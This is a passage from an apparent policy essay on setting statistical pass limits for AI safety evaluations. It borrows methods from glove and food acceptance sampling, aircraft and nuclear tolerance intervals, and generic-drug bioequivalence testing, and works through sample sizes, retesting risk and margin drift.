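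For a new frontier model, the regulator should write the limit as a lot tolerance percent defective (LTPD), so that the test protects the public from that particular model. The Atomic Energy Commission made this choice for nuclear reactor components in 1973. Its standard kept the military sampling plans but selected them by LTPD and purchaser's risk, to assure the quality of each batch.

### Plans for medical gloves and Salmonella

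The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses sampling plans from the ISO tables to accept or reject batches of medical gloves. Under its glove rule, 21 CFR 800.20, testers pour a litre of water into each sampled glove and check for leaks immediately and again after two minutes. The AQL is 1.5% for surgeons' gloves and 2.5% for examination gloves, which fits the greater exposure to blood in surgery.

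Both limits were previously looser, at 2.5% and 4%. The FDA tightened them in a 2006 rule to reduce the spread of HIV and other blood-borne infections, and the new limits matched the industry's own consensus standards. They therefore reflect both the harm from a leak and what manufacturers could achieve. The FDA could defend the limits in public on those two grounds, although they don't determine a figure of exactly 1.5%.

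The FDA's sampling plans for Salmonella set no AQL. Its laboratory manual, the *Bacteriological Analytical Manual*, bases the sample size on who will eat the food and how it will be processed. Testers take 15 units of 25 grams if cooking or another process would normally kill the bacteria before anyone eats the food. Otherwise, they take 30 units if the food is for the general public and 60 if it is for infants, the elderly or the sick. In each case, a single positive result fails the batch.

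If all 60, 30 or 15 sampled units test clean, the upper bound on the share of contaminated units is 4.9%, 9.5% or 18.1% respectively, at 95% confidence. Even the strictest plan has a 55% chance of passing a batch in which 1% of units are contaminated. The main protection against Salmonella therefore has to come from hygiene in production and from cooking. The plans use larger samples for more dangerous foods, but the sample sizes don't imply that 4.9% contamination is acceptable in food for infants.

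### What carries over to AI models

The military standard sorts defects by severity. A critical defect is likely to endanger people or to stop a major item, such as a ship or missile, from doing its job. A major defect is likely to cause failure or make the product much less usable, and a minor one has little effect on use. Different classes can have different AQLs, and the switching rules apply to each class separately. An AI standard could do the same, with one limit for help with weapons and a looser one for insulting answers. A model that helped with weapons too often would then fail even if it rarely gave insulting answers.

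For the most serious class of defects, those that could cause a safety hazard, the Hanford Engineering Development Laboratory says that the buyer should probably inspect every item, although human inspection catches only 85% to 95% of bad product even under the best conditions. AI regulators don't have this option, because before a model is released, nobody can inspect every answer it will ever give.

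The operating characteristic curve applies directly to AI model tests, and a regulator should publish one with every test. Two tests can have the same limit and confidence level but give a good model very different chances of passing, as the 299-prompt and 628-prompt tests do. Developers could use the curves to see how good a model has to be before it is likely to pass.

Acceptance sampling also allows more testing after a borderline result through a double sampling plan, which sets the rules for a second sample before the first one begins. *Attribute Sampling Plans* gives one that matches the 134-item plan. Inspectors test 88 items, accept the batch if no more than one is defective and refuse it if four or more are. If two or three are defective, they test another 88 and accept the batch if the two samples together contain no more than four defective items. A batch with 5% defective still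 passes about 7.8% of the time, but for a batch with 1% defective, the average sample falls from 134 items to about 106. A developer could therefore test more after one failure without raising the consumer's risk, provided the plan allowed for it from the start.

Resubmission after a refusal needs stricter rules. If the FDA allows the owner of a refused batch of gloves to recondition it, an independent laboratory must retest the batch under a tightened plan. For a batch of 1,201 to 3,200 surgeons' gloves, the tightened plan in the table allows at most three defective gloves in a sample of 125.

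A regulator could likewise require a developer to explain what caused a failure, correct it and pass a stricter test with fresh prompts. If the rules allowed two attempts, each requiring zero failures on 368 prompts, a model at the 1-in-100 failure limit would have just under a 5% chance of passing on either attempt, even if the correction had achieved nothing.

Random sampling from a defined batch is much harder to reproduce with AI models. A glove inspector can draw from the same boxes that hospitals will later open, so the sample represents the gloves people will use. Model testers can't draw from future requests, so they have to argue separately that their prompts resemble what users will ask next year.

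Factory plans also assume discrete items that fail independently. If the machine is running steadily, one torn glove is weak evidence that the next is torn, but a request that gets a harmful answer from a model will often get one again when reworded. An attacker can also keep rewriting a request until the model complies, whereas a surgeon takes the next glove from the box.

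## Tolerance intervals in aircraft and nuclear regulation

Acceptance sampling sorts items into good and defective, but many safety questions concern a measured quantity, such as the strength of a metal part or the temperature of reactor fuel in an accident. For these, engineers need a value that nearly all cases will stay above or below. They can get it from a tolerance interval, which is a range, calculated from a sample, that contains at least a stated share of the population (the coverage) at a stated confidence level. The two numbers are usually written as a pair, so 95/95 means 95% coverage with 95% confidence.

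Tolerance intervals are easy to confuse with confidence intervals for a mean. Suppose an engineer breaks 100 metal samples whose strengths follow a normal distribution, and finds an average of 500 megapascals with a standard deviation of 20. The 95% confidence interval for the mean runs from 496 to 504, but about 42% of parts are weaker than 496. A designer who needs 95% confidence that 99% of parts will exceed a given strength should use the tolerance limit, which is about 446. More testing would shrink the confidence interval towards a single point, while the tolerance limit would settle near 453, the strength that exactly 99% of parts exceed if the sample's average and spread are accurate.

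### Wilks's formula

The figure of 446 is right only if strengths follow a normal distribution. In 1941, the American statistician Samuel Wilks found a method that does not require this assumption, in response to a problem posed by Walter Shewhart, a founder of statistical quality control. Mendizábal Sanz (2024) recounts the history and explains the method in *Basis of Best-Estimate Plus Uncertainties (BEPU) Methodologies in Deterministic Safety Analysis*, a monograph from Spain's nuclear regulator.

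Let Q be the value that a share γ of the population falls below. A single random result is below Q with probability γ. The largest of n independent results is below Q only if all n of them are, which has probability γⁿ. In every other case the largest result is at least Q, so at least a share γ of the population lies below it. The largest result is therefore an upper bound on a share γ of the population, with confidence

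1 − γⁿ

The argument works for a continuous distribution of any shape. With 58 results, the chance that all of them fall below the 95th percentile is 5.1%, and with 59 it is 4.85%, so 59 is the smallest sample that gives 95/95. The same formula gives the other sample sizes:

| Coverage | Results needed at 95% confidence | Results needed at 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 44 |
| 95% | 59 | 90 |
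| 99% | 299 | 459 |

The last row matches the zero-failure test for a failure rate limit of 1 in 100, because if the largest of 299 results is below some threshold, none of the 299 exceeded it. Using the second-largest result as the bound corresponds to allowing one failure. Unlike these tests, a tolerance limit gives a value in the units of the measurement, and the engineer can calculate it without first defining a failure.

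### Aircraft parts and the consequence of failure

US rules for large aircraft set the coverage according to what happens if a part breaks. Under 14 CFR 25.613, *Material strength properties and material design values*, if the load is carried by a single member whose failure would make the component lose its structural integrity, the designer must use a strength that the material will reach with 99 percent probability and 95 percent confidence. If the structure is redundant, so that other members would safely take over the load, 90 percent probability is enough, still with 95 percent confidence.

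Both cases require the same confidence but different coverage. The single member needs 299 test specimens and the redundant one needs 29 under Wilks's formula, with the smallest result as a lower bound. Manufacturers can use fewer if they can justify assuming a particular distribution, since the rule requires only "enough tests" to set the values statistically.

The rule gives no reason for choosing 99% and 90%. A simple calculation gives at best a rough justification for them. If two members each have a 10% chance of being weaker than the design value, and the chances are independent, both will be weak 1% of the time, the same chance the rule allows for a single member. But the chances may not be independent, because two parts cut from the same poor batch of metal could easily both be weak.

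A coverage of 99% means that one part in 100 may be weaker than the designer assumed. A weaker part still holds unless the load exceeds its actual strength, and a separate rule, 14 CFR 25.303, generally requires designers to multiply the highest loads expected in service by a safety factor of 1.5. Designers must also allow for temperature and moisture where these matter. A manufacturer can use a higher design strength if it tests a specimen of each individual item before use, because it then doesn't have to rely on statistics about other items.

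### From pessimistic reactor models to 95/95

If a large pipe breaks in a water-cooled reactor, coolant escapes and the fuel heats up. Under rules US regulators adopted in 1974, emergency cooling must keep the metal cladding around the fuel at or below 2,200°F (about 1,200°C). Operators demonstrate this by computer simulation because they can't test it by breaking pipes in working reactors. The 1974 rules required deliberately pessimistic assumptions in the simulations, such as that the reactor was running at 102% power, a requirement the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) revised in 2000.

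Research after 1974 showed that cladding would stay much cooler in a real accident than these simulations predicted. The NRC's *Best-Estimate Calculations of Emergency Core Cooling System Performance* (1989) explains that the pessimistic limits restricted how some plants could operate and drew regulatory and industry staff away from real safety issues and into analyses with "assumptions known to be nonphysical". As an interim step in 1983, the regulator let companies use statistical uncertainty analysis to justify relaxing any pessimistic assumption that the law did not require, according to the NRC's *Statistical Methods for ECCS Analysis*.

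An NRC options paper then considered two ways to allow fully realistic models. The NRC could lower the 2,200°F limit to leave room for the models' errors, or keep the limit and require operators to calculate the uncertainty. It kept the limit, and its *Emergency Core Cooling Systems; Revisions to Acceptance Criteria* (1988) allowed realistic models. Operators must now show a "high level of probability" that the reactor would stay within the limits. The rule, *Acceptance criteria for emergency core cooling systems for light-water nuclear power reactors* in the eCFR, still does not specify a numerical probability.

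The 95% figure came from the 1989 guide, in which the NRC accepted it mainly for consistency with "standard engineering practice" in this field. NRC staff had already accepted 95% for a measure of how close fuel is to being blanketed in steam, which would stop water from cooling it properly. The guide does not derive the figure from the harm an overheated core would cause.

The 95% confidence level has an even weaker basis, since it entered nuclear regulation along with a convenient calculation. The guide did not require a confidence level. If an operator could justify a normal distribution, it could take the average plus two standard deviations, which is about the 97.7th percentile, and the margin above the 95th would cover doubts about the distribution. According to *Probabilistic risk bounds for the characterization of radiological contamination* (2017), the German nuclear safety institute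 GRS introduced Wilks's formula to the field at the beginning of the 1990s, and it used 95% confidence. Mendizábal Sanz reports that regulators began to require an explicit percentile and confidence level only after the method had become popular.

The method is popular partly because it is simple. An analyst draws a random value for each uncertain input, such as how well the fuel conducts heat, and runs the simulation once. After 59 runs, each with new random values, the analyst compares the highest cladding temperature with 2,200°F. The number of uncertain inputs doesn't affect the number of runs needed, which helps when each run takes a lot of computing time.

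### The other margins behind the nuclear figure

The 5% chance of exceeding the limit applies only after a serious accident has begun. Operators search for the break size and location that produce the highest temperature, and assume the single safety-system failure that would make the accident worst. For quantities that the plant's licence restricts, they generally assume the least favourable value the licence allows or give values near it substantial weight. The 59 runs vary only what remains uncertain after these choices.

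As a hypothetical example, if a break that severe happened once in 10,000 years of operating a reactor, a 5% chance of exceeding the limit would mean exceeding it once in 200,000 years. Even then, the containment building would still stand between the damaged fuel and the public. The 95/95 criterion is the least protective part of this system, and a regulator who borrowed it alone would leave out the rarity of the accident, the worst-case assumptions and the containment building.

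### What 59 runs can miss

The bound from 59 runs is usually too high. Hallee and Metzroth (2017), in *Evaluation of Wilks' One-sided Non-parametric Formula Against Analytical Parametric Methods*, tested the formula on a standard normal distribution, whose 95th percentile is known to be 1.645. Their average bound from 59 runs was 2.313, or 40.6% too high. Hallee (2019), in *Non-parametric Statistical Safety Analysis Tools to Support ATR Conversion to LEU*, describes repeating each test 10,000 times and gives the same results, which improve when a larger sample allows a lower-ranked result to serve as the bound:

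| Runs | Result used as the bound | Average overshoot | Percentile the average bound reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | Largest | 40.6% | 99.0 |
| 93 | Second-largest | 28.6% | 98.3 |
| 124 | Third-largest | 23.6% | 97.9 |
| 153 | Fourth-largest | 20.9% | 97.7 |
| 181 | Fifth-largest | 18.8% | 97.5 |

Every plan in the table gives 95/95. Hallee and Metzroth recommended 153 runs for a research reactor in Idaho as a compromise between accuracy and computing time. The percentages exaggerate the problem somewhat because the test distribution averages zero. If peak temperatures averaged 1,500°F with a standard deviation of 100°F, the same error would be 67°F on a true value of about 1,665°F, or 4%.

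The bound also varies widely from one set of runs to the next. In *Statistical considerations on safety analysis* (2005), Pál and Makai drew 1,000 samples of 58 results each from a skewed distribution whose 95th percentile was 27.7. The largest result in each sample ranged from 22.6 to 132.3. It was above the true percentile in 949 of the 1,000 samples, consistent with the method's 95% confidence level. Pál and Makai still thought the method unsuitable for safety decisions, because a second analyst could easily get a much higher answer than the first. *Remarks on the statistical aspects of the safety analysis* (2013) makes the same objection.

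They suggest counting the runs that stay within the limit and calculating an exact confidence bound from the count. This avoids reporting an erratic maximum, but when no run exceeds the limit, it gives the same verdict as Wilks's formula. Using more runs would help more. In Pál and Makai's example, only 0.9% of results would exceed a limit of 40, well inside the 5% allowed. A 59-run test would still reject this design about 40% of the time, compared with about 5% for the 153-run test.

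Repeated testing raises the consumer's risk here too, and people outside the company may not know how many times it ran the simulations. A design with exactly 5% of results over the limit has a 39% chance of passing at least one of ten tests of 59 runs each.

Reactor operators must also limit how much of the cladding oxidises and how much hydrogen the core produces. If each of three quantities stays within its limit in 95% of cases, all three may do so together in as few as 85%. Abraham Wald's extension of Wilks's method gives a joint 95/95 bound on two quantities with 93 runs, on three with 124 and on five with 181. Mendizábal Sanz shows that 59 runs are still enough for a pass-or-fail test. The analyst divides each quantity by its limit, takes the largest ratio from each run, and checks that all 59 of these ratios are below one.

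More runs cannot correct an error in the simulation. If the simulation calculates temperatures 100°F too low, 59 runs and 59,000 runs will both give bounds about 100°F too low. The NRC therefore expects operators to check their simulations against experiments at several scales. It warns that most test facilities are much smaller than power reactors and use electrically heated rods in place of nuclear fuel. Under the eCFR text, an operator who finds an error that shifts the calculated peak temperature by more than 50°F must report it within 30 days.

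AI evaluations often have the same weakness, because one model may play the user and another score the answers. A regulator could copy the reporting rule and require developers to disclose any later discovery, such as a faulty automated judge, that would have changed a test result by more than a set amount.

### Severity scores and graded limits for AI

Tolerance limits would suit AI harms that vary in size. Suppose a developer tests an AI agent on 299 randomly chosen bookkeeping tasks and records how much money each one would have lost the client. If the largest loss is $4,000, the developer can state with 95% confidence that at least 99% of such tasks lose no more than that. A test that only counted losses above $5,000 would have recorded zero failures whether the largest loss was $50 or $4,900. However, the bound doesn't limit losses in the remaining 1% of tasks, where the worst harm would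 be.

The measurement needs a fine enough scale. Angell and colleagues' judge scored harmfulness in steps of 0.25, up to a maximum of 1. If even one of 299 answers scored 1, the bound would be 1 and would rule out no possible score. The limit chosen for a score also needs a justification. Reactor engineers have physical reasons to limit cladding temperature, but there is no comparable reason to set the limit for a harmfulness score at 0.75.

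The method can also bound the worst of many attempts. If an attacker can try each request 100 times, testers could draw 59 requests at random, try each one 100 times and record only its highest score. The largest of those 59 scores is a 95/95 bound on what such an attacker would get. This takes 5,900 answers, about as many as testers would need if they drew every answer independently and calculated the worst of 100 from the results. But that calculation is valid only if repeated attempts on the same request are independent, which they are not. Treating each set of 100 attempts as one trial avoids the assumption. The 59 requests must still be a random sample, so a red team that chooses its prompts by judgment can't use the formula.

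A regulator could adapt the aircraft rule by requiring the higher coverage where the model's refusal is the only barrier to a serious harm, and accepting less where a separate filter would block the harmful answer anyway. The aircraft rule allows lower coverage only if the other structural members can safely carry the load, so a developer should have to show that the filter works on the requests that get past the model. If one disguised request can get past both, they should count as one barrier. A model whose weights anyone can download should also count as one barrier, because users can run it without the developer's filter.

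The aircraft and nuclear percentages would be far too weak for a widely used model. If people used a model a billion times, 95% coverage would allow 50 million uses to exceed the bound, and 99% would allow 10 million. The nuclear 5% applies only after a rare pipe break, whereas the model's 5% would apply to every use. A regulator that accepted at most 1,000 such uses in a billion would again need a limit of 1 in 1,000,000, and therefore roughly three million trials.

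## Bioequivalence and comparison with a product already approved

The limits for gloves and reactor fuel are absolute, but a regulator can also compare a new product with one it has already approved. Drug regulators do this with generic drugs, whose makers don't have to repeat the trials that showed the original to be safe and effective. Instead, they have to show bioequivalence, which means that the generic delivers the active ingredient into the blood at about the same rate and to about the same extent as the original. *Comparing Generic and Innovator Drugs* (Davit, Nwakama and colleagues, 2009) explains the underlying assumption that a generic with the same amount of the same ingredient should have the same effect if it produces the same blood levels.

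### What a generic drug must show

In the usual study, healthy volunteers take the generic and the original in random order, with enough time between doses for the first to leave the body. The FDA's guidance for makers of generics, *Bioequivalence Studies With Pharmacokinetic Endpoints for Drugs Submitted Under an ANDA* (2026), recommends 12 to 18 blood samples per dose for most drugs. Plotted against time, the drug concentrations form a curve that rises and then falls. The area under the curve (AUC) measures total exposure to the drug, and the peak concentration (Cmax) indicates how quickly the body absorbs it.

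For each measure, the analyst calculates the ratio of the generic's average to the original's, with a 90% confidence interval. The generic passes only if both intervals lie entirely within 80% to 125%. The FDA applies these limits to two decimal places, so an interval that starts at 79.99% fails.

The analysis uses ratios because of how the body handles drugs. For a given person,

AUC = F × D / CL

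where D is the dose, F is the fraction absorbed and CL is the clearance, or how fast the body removes the drug. Clearance differs a great deal between people. If it stays the same in one volunteer on both occasions, it cancels out of the ratio, which then compares only the amounts absorbed. Taking logarithms turns the ratio into a difference, which standard statistical methods can handle. It also explains the lopsided limits. The logarithm of 0.80 is −0.223 and that of 1.25 is +0.223, so the limits are equally far from zero, and the verdict is the same whichever product goes on top of the ratio.

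Checking that the whole 90% interval lies between 80% and 125% is equivalent to running two one-sided tests, each with a 5% risk of error. One test has to rule out that the generic delivers less than 80% of the original's exposure, and the other that it delivers more than 125%. A 90% interval leaves 5% on each side, so each end is a one-sided 95% confidence bound. The consumer's risk is 5% rather than 10%, because the true ratio can't be both below 80% and above 125%.

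### How many volunteers a study needs

Suppose a person's exposure to the drug varies by 20% from one dose to the next. On the log scale, that is a standard deviation σ of 0.198. If n volunteers each take both products once, the 90% interval for the log of the ratio is

observed value ± t × σ × √(2/n)

where t comes from a standard table and is 1.73 for 20 volunteers. The interval then extends 0.109 either side of the observed value, and it fits between the limits only if the observed ratio is between about 89% and 112%. A generic whose true ratio is 95% achieves this about 83% of the time.

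The FDA's draft guidance *Statistical Approaches to Establishing Bioequivalence* (2022) recommends at least 80% power, so 20 volunteers are just enough. If exposure varies by 30% from dose to dose, the same generic would pass less than half the time with 20 volunteers, and the study would need 40. At 50% variation, it would need 98.

A small study mainly hurts the company that runs it. With few volunteers, the confidence interval is wide, so good generics fail more often, but the chance of passing a generic at the equivalence limit never rises above 5%. Companies therefore have a reason to run large enough studies even if no rule requires it. AI developers have the opposite incentive when a standard is based only on whether their tests found a problem, because smaller tests find fewer problems.

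### Why finding no difference proves nothing

If a company could instead claim equivalence whenever it found no significant difference between the two averages, a generic could pass on weak evidence and an equivalent one could fail. Suppose a study has 12 volunteers, exposure varies by 30% from dose to dose, and the generic delivers 20% less than the original. That difference isn't statistically significant at the usual 5% level, so the generic would pass, even though its 90% interval of 64% to 99% extends well below the lower limit. With 100 volunteers, 10% variation and a generic that delivers 3% less, the difference is significant, so the generic would fail, although its interval of 95% to 99% is well within the limits.

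The FDA used this kind of test in the early years of its generic drug programme, according to Davit and colleagues. It then also required the study to have an estimated 80% power to detect a 20% difference. Schütz (2019), in *History lessons*, dates this "80/20 rule" to a workshop in December 1971.

Schütz also quotes a rule that the FDA proposed in 1978 for one class of antidepressants. It required at least 75% of volunteers to absorb more than 75% as much from the new product as from the reference. This 75/75 rule was based on individual results rather than averages, but it did not account for ordinary variation. If exposure varies by 30% from dose to dose, a product identical to the reference would fail about 36% of the time in a study of 20 volunteers.

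*A Comparison of the Two One-Sided Tests Procedure and the Power Approach* (1987), by the FDA statistician Schuirmann, is largely why the two one-sided tests replaced the power rule. In one of its examples, the products count as equivalent if their averages differ by no more than 20 units. A study that finds a difference of 10 units with a standard error of 6 passes the power rule as evidence of equivalence, but a more precise study that finds the same difference with a standard error of 2 fails. Under the two one-sided tests, the imprecise study fails and the precise one passes, which is the sensible result.

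The power rule also failed to control the consumer's risk. Schuirmann calculated that this risk could reach 6% in a study of 12 volunteers and 9.6% in one of 42, and would approach 20% in very large studies, although many users assumed it was 5%. In 1992 the FDA recommended the two one-sided tests, with the 90% interval, for standard bioequivalence studies.

### Where the 20% margin came from

Schuirmann's argument settled how to test against an equivalence margin, the largest difference from the reference that still counts as equivalent, but not how large the margin should be. Schuirmann wrote that the margin should be set by experts in medicine and drug formulation, "not by the statistician!" Davit and colleagues report that FDA medical experts decided that a 20% difference in blood levels would not matter clinically for most drugs. The 2022 draft also attributes the limits to clinical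 judgement about which products should be kept off the market.

BEBAC, Schütz's website on bioequivalence, calls the 20% margin arbitrary, "as any other", and describes the whole approach as an ad hoc answer to a pressing problem of the 1970s. It still defends the approach because decades of switching between original and generic drugs have produced few signs of trouble. That defence is reasonable, but this evidence did not exist when the FDA chose the margin. The first margin for AI models will also rest on judgement, and the regulator should say so and plan to check the margin against what happens after release.

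### How close approved generics are

Davit and colleagues at the FDA collected 2,070 studies of generics that the agency approved between 1996 and 2007. On average, the generic differed from the original by 3.56% in AUC and 4.35% in Cmax. In nearly 98% of the studies, AUC differed by less than 10%. *Investigation into the interchangeability of generic formulations using immunosuppressants* examined another 120 studies and found similar average differences of 4.5% for AUC and 5.1% for Cmax, with a maximum of 18.5%.

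The whole confidence interval has to fit within the limits, and an observed difference of more than 12% or 13% usually pushes one end outside them. Generics are therefore unlikely to pass with the 20% or 25% difference from the original that many people believe is allowed. Much of the remaining difference may be due to chance, since two identical products tested in 30 volunteers with 20% variation would differ by about 4% on average. Davit and colleagues included only studies that had passed, so their sample makes generics look somewhat closer to the originals than they are.

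A French case shows that a comparison of averages can miss effects on individual patients. In 2017 the maker of Lévothyrox, a thyroid drug, replaced one of the drug's inactive ingredients. A study of 204 people had compared the old and new versions under stricter limits of 90% to 111%, and BEBAC gives the 90% interval for AUC as 95.6% to 103.2%. After the new version went on sale, the French drug agency received 9,000 reports of side effects within 24 days, and the health minister asked the company to bring the old version back temporarily. The agency later found no new type of side effect, but accepted that some patients' thyroid levels could become unbalanced during the switch.

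The averages may have matched while some patients absorbed more of the drug and others less. This is more plausible than the explanation BEBAC thinks most likely, that the study passed by chance, because a product truly at the 90% limit would produce such a good result far less than once in 1,000 studies. The FDA introduced a method in 2001 that compared products person by person, but regulators don't currently use it.

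An AI model could likewise match its predecessor's average rate of harmful answers while giving fewer harmful answers about fraud but more about self-harm. A regulator that cares about both topics should set a separate margin for each.

### Narrower and wider limits

The FDA's May 2026 guidance adjusts the limits for two groups of drugs. It consists of guidance for makers of generics and a statistical companion, *Statistical Approaches to Establishing Bioequivalence* (2026), which replaces a 2001 version. In its notice announcing the companion, the FDA (2026) says it added detail on how the limits scale with a drug's variability.

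The narrower limits apply to drugs for which a small change in dose or blood level can make treatment fail or cause serious harm. Each volunteer takes each product twice, so the analyst can measure how much exposure to the original varies from dose to dose. The less that exposure varies, the closer the generic has to be to the original. Under the 2022 draft, the generic must also meet the ordinary 80% to 125% limits, and the study must show that the generic's variability isn't much greater than the original's.

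The wider limits are for highly variable drugs, whose levels in the same person vary by 30% or more from dose to dose. The formula in the 2022 draft allows a true ratio of about 77% to 130% for a drug that varies by 30%, and about 66% to 152% for one that varies by 50%. The observed ratio must still be between 80% and 125%. Patients on such a drug already have large swings in their drug levels, so a moderate shift in the average matters less to them. With the wider limits, companies also don't have to recruit very large numbers of volunteers.

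The FDA's claim that the consumer's risk stays acceptable depends on measuring that risk against the widened limits, as a slide from the Global Bioequivalence Harmonisation Initiative (2022) shows. The risk would be higher if measured against a limit of 125%.

AI regulators should be willing to copy the narrower limits but wary of copying the wider ones. A highly variable drug varies within the same patient however the study is designed. If an AI test gives erratic results because it has too few prompts or an inconsistent judge, the developer can add prompts or fix the judge, and a wider margin would reward the developer for not doing so.

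### The duty to submit every study

Companies must give the FDA the results of every bioequivalence study they ran on the same formulation, including pilot studies and failures, and should explain why any study failed. Until July 2009, they could leave out the failures. A company could therefore repeat a study until it passed, which raises the consumer's risk just as retesting a failed AI model does.

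The FDA also restricts what companies can do with a study's data. They can't drop a volunteer just because the results look odd, and dosing a few people again to show that the results were a fluke isn't accepted as evidence for doing so. Companies must also keep samples of both products for five years.

A rule for AI would need a broader definition of "the same formulation". Developers test many versions of a model during training, and each could count as a new formulation, which would let them leave almost every failure out of their reports. Developers should therefore have to report every run of the approval test, on any version of the model. They should also keep the tested version and the reference so that the regulator can repeat the comparison.

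### Judging a new AI model against a released one

The case for bioequivalence depends on the two products containing the same active ingredient. A new frontier model has no such link with its predecessor. It may refuse harmful requests just as often but give much more useful help when it fails to refuse, so the same failure rate would mean more harm.

Comparison is better suited to small changes, such as compressing an approved model or giving it light extra training. Drug companies use bioequivalence this way too. BEBAC estimates that makers of original drugs run about 30% of all bioequivalence trials, many of them to support changes to their own products.

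The regulator should choose the reference product. The FDA names the product that each generic must match, so the applicant can't pick one that is easy to match. If AI developers could choose, they could compare a new model with the weakest one still on sale.

The regulator also has to choose which outcomes to compare. The FDA uses total exposure and peak exposure because a drug could match on one but not the other. For an AI model, the outcomes might be the share of harmful requests that succeed on the first attempt and the share that succeed within 100 attempts. Requiring a pass on both doesn't increase the consumer's risk, but it makes a good model more likely to fail. If the two results were independent and a good model had an 80% chance of passing each, it would pass both 64% of the time.

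Drugs need an upper and a lower limit, since too much may poison the patient and too little may not work. A rate of harmful answers needs only an upper limit, because lower is always better. In this one-limit test, called a non-inferiority test, the developer has to show that the new model's rate does not exceed the reference model's by more than the margin. But a model could pass by refusing nearly everything, so the regulator may want a second non-inferiority test on how often it helps with legitimate requests.

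The FDA already uses a one-sided test for a problem similar to the AI one. Some opioid pills are designed to be hard to crush, dissolve or inject, and the maker of a generic version has to show that its pill deters abuse at least as well as the original. In the 2022 draft, the tests move from easier to harder conditions, and the product must pass each stage before the next one counts. This keeps the overall risk of a false pass at 5%. An AI test could similarly start with plain harmful requests, then move to reworded ones and finally to long expert attacks.

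The margin should reflect how much extra harm the regulator would accept. If a model receives a million harmful requests a day and answers 1% of them harmfully, a margin set at 10% of that rate would allow 1,000 more harmful answers a day. The 125% limit used for drugs would allow 2,500 more.

### How many prompts a comparison takes

Kaur calculates that it takes about 3,679 prompts per model to detect a fall in the rate of harmful answers from 1% to 0.5%, with 80% power and a 5% risk of a false positive. This is the sample size for showing that a new model is better. Showing that it is not much worse is a different task, but the same formula covers both:

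n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (δ + p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is the reference's true rate, p₂ is the new model's, and δ is the margin. The two numbers in the first bracket set the 5% risk and the 80% power. Kaur's figure comes from setting p₁ to 1%, p₂ to 0.5% and δ to zero. If both models truly have a rate of 1%, the formula gives these sample sizes for non-inferiority:

| Highest rate allowed for the new model | Margin, in percentage points | Prompts per model |
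|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1 | 1,225 |
| 1.5% | 0.5 | 4,897 |
| 1.25% | 0.25 | 19,587 |
| 1.1% | 0.1 | 122,415 |

Halving the margin quadruples the number of prompts. A margin of 10% of the reference's rate takes more than 120,000 prompts for each model. Drug companies usually run non-inferiority tests at a stricter 2.5% risk, according to BEBAC. Using that level here would require 27% more prompts.

If a developer runs Kaur's 3,679 prompts on an old and a new model and each gives 37 harmful answers, the data don't show that the new model is as safe as the old one. At 95% confidence, the new model's rate could still be 0.38 percentage points higher, or 38% above the old model's rate of about 1%. The new model would pass with a margin of 0.5 points but not with one of 0.25.

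The test requires far fewer prompts when the new model is better than the reference. If the new model's true rate is 0.5% and the reference's is 1%, about 2,555 prompts per model are enough to show that the new model is no more than 0.1 percentage points worse. A tight margin therefore mainly burdens developers whose new models are no safer than their old ones.

Developers can also use fewer prompts by giving both models the same ones, just as the drug studies give every volunteer both products. If half of each model's failures occur on prompts where the other also fails, a margin of 0.5 points requires about 2,500 prompts instead of 4,897. The analysis has to account for the pairing, and groups of similar prompts would still raise the number needed.

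### When the reference is unsafe or badly measured

Approval of a generic drug relies on the evidence that the original drug is safe. An AI model used as the reference may have no comparable evidence, because it may have been released before any standard existed. If the reference model answers 5% of harmful requests, a new model that does the same will pass the comparison. The EU Code's "similarly safe or safer" provision, which can exempt a model from outside testing, relies on such a comparison. A regulator should accept a comparison in place of other evidence only if the reference model has met an absolute limit.

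A weak test can make two very different models look alike. Suppose the reference model gives harmful answers 1% of the time and the new model 3%, but the automated judge misses four out of five of them. The measured rates are then 0.2% and 0.6%, a difference of 0.4 percentage points instead of 2. The new model would pass a large enough test with a margin of 0.5 points.

Some generic drugs, such as skin creams, can't be judged by blood levels, so the company compares how well patients do on each product. The FDA recommends adding a third group that gets a placebo, and both products have to beat it. If they don't, the study couldn't have detected a difference between them. The equivalent for AI would be to add a third model with its safeguards removed. The test should find far more harmful answers from that model. Kaur's reporting template includes a similar check.

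Old results for the reference model aren't good enough for this comparison. If a developer's earlier report recorded two harmful answers in 200, the observed rate is 1%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.1% to 3.6%. A developer that treated the 1% as exact would ignore that uncertainty when judging its new model. Bioequivalence studies avoid this by measuring both products in the same study. Testers should likewise run new tests on both models, with the same prompts, settings and judge.

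If testers collected the prompts by attacking the reference model and kept the ones that worked, the reference will look worse than it would on fresh attacks. The new model might seem safer just because nobody has spent months looking for its weaknesses. Testers need to put comparable effort into attacking both models.

### Small margins that add up

If each new model's rate of harmful answers may be up to 10% higher than its predecessor's, the fifth successor's rate could be 1.1⁵ = 1.61 times the original, although every model passed its comparison. An original model with a rate of 0.7% would meet a limit of 1%, but its fifth successor could exceed that limit, at 1.13%. With a margin of 25%, the fifth successor's rate could be about three times the original.

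Drug statisticians call this problem drift. *A Review of Study Design and Statistical Analysis for Orally Administered Products* (Patterson and Jones, 2006) cites a 1996 paper by Anderson and Hauck on the potential for drift when equivalence passes from one product to the next.

The 61% is the most the rule would tolerate, not a forecast. A successor exactly 10% worse would have only a 5% chance of passing, so five in a row would be very unlikely to pass. Smaller declines are more worrying because, with enough prompts, a developer could pass a model that is 8% worse almost every time, and five such successors would raise the rate by 47%. This could happen without anyone intending it if each team accepted a slight loss of safety in exchange for a more useful model.

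The remedy is to compare every successor with the same fixed reference. The tenth generic version of a drug, for example, has to match the product the FDA has designated, not the ninth version. If all five AI models had to be within 10% of the original, the fifth could be at most 10% worse. Testers could still include the latest model to see what users would gain or lose by switching. Hammami, De Padua and colleagues (2017), in *Generic-reference and generic-generic bioequivalence*, similarly tested three generics of each drug alongside the reference so they could also compare the generics with one another.

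A fixed reference model doesn't stay useful forever. An old model may give no harmful help with a difficult task because it can't do the task, and a more capable successor would then have to match its rate of zero. Developers may also want to stop maintaining a model that nobody uses. The FDA faces a milder version of this problem when a company withdraws an original drug. The agency then designates another product as the standard.

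An AI regulator could do the same, provided the replacement meets the absolute limit and any amount by which it is worse than the old reference counts toward the total allowance. If the replacement is 6% worse than the old reference and the total allowance is 10%, later models can be at most about 3.8% worse than the replacement.

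## Deriving the limit and the confidence level from the costs of error

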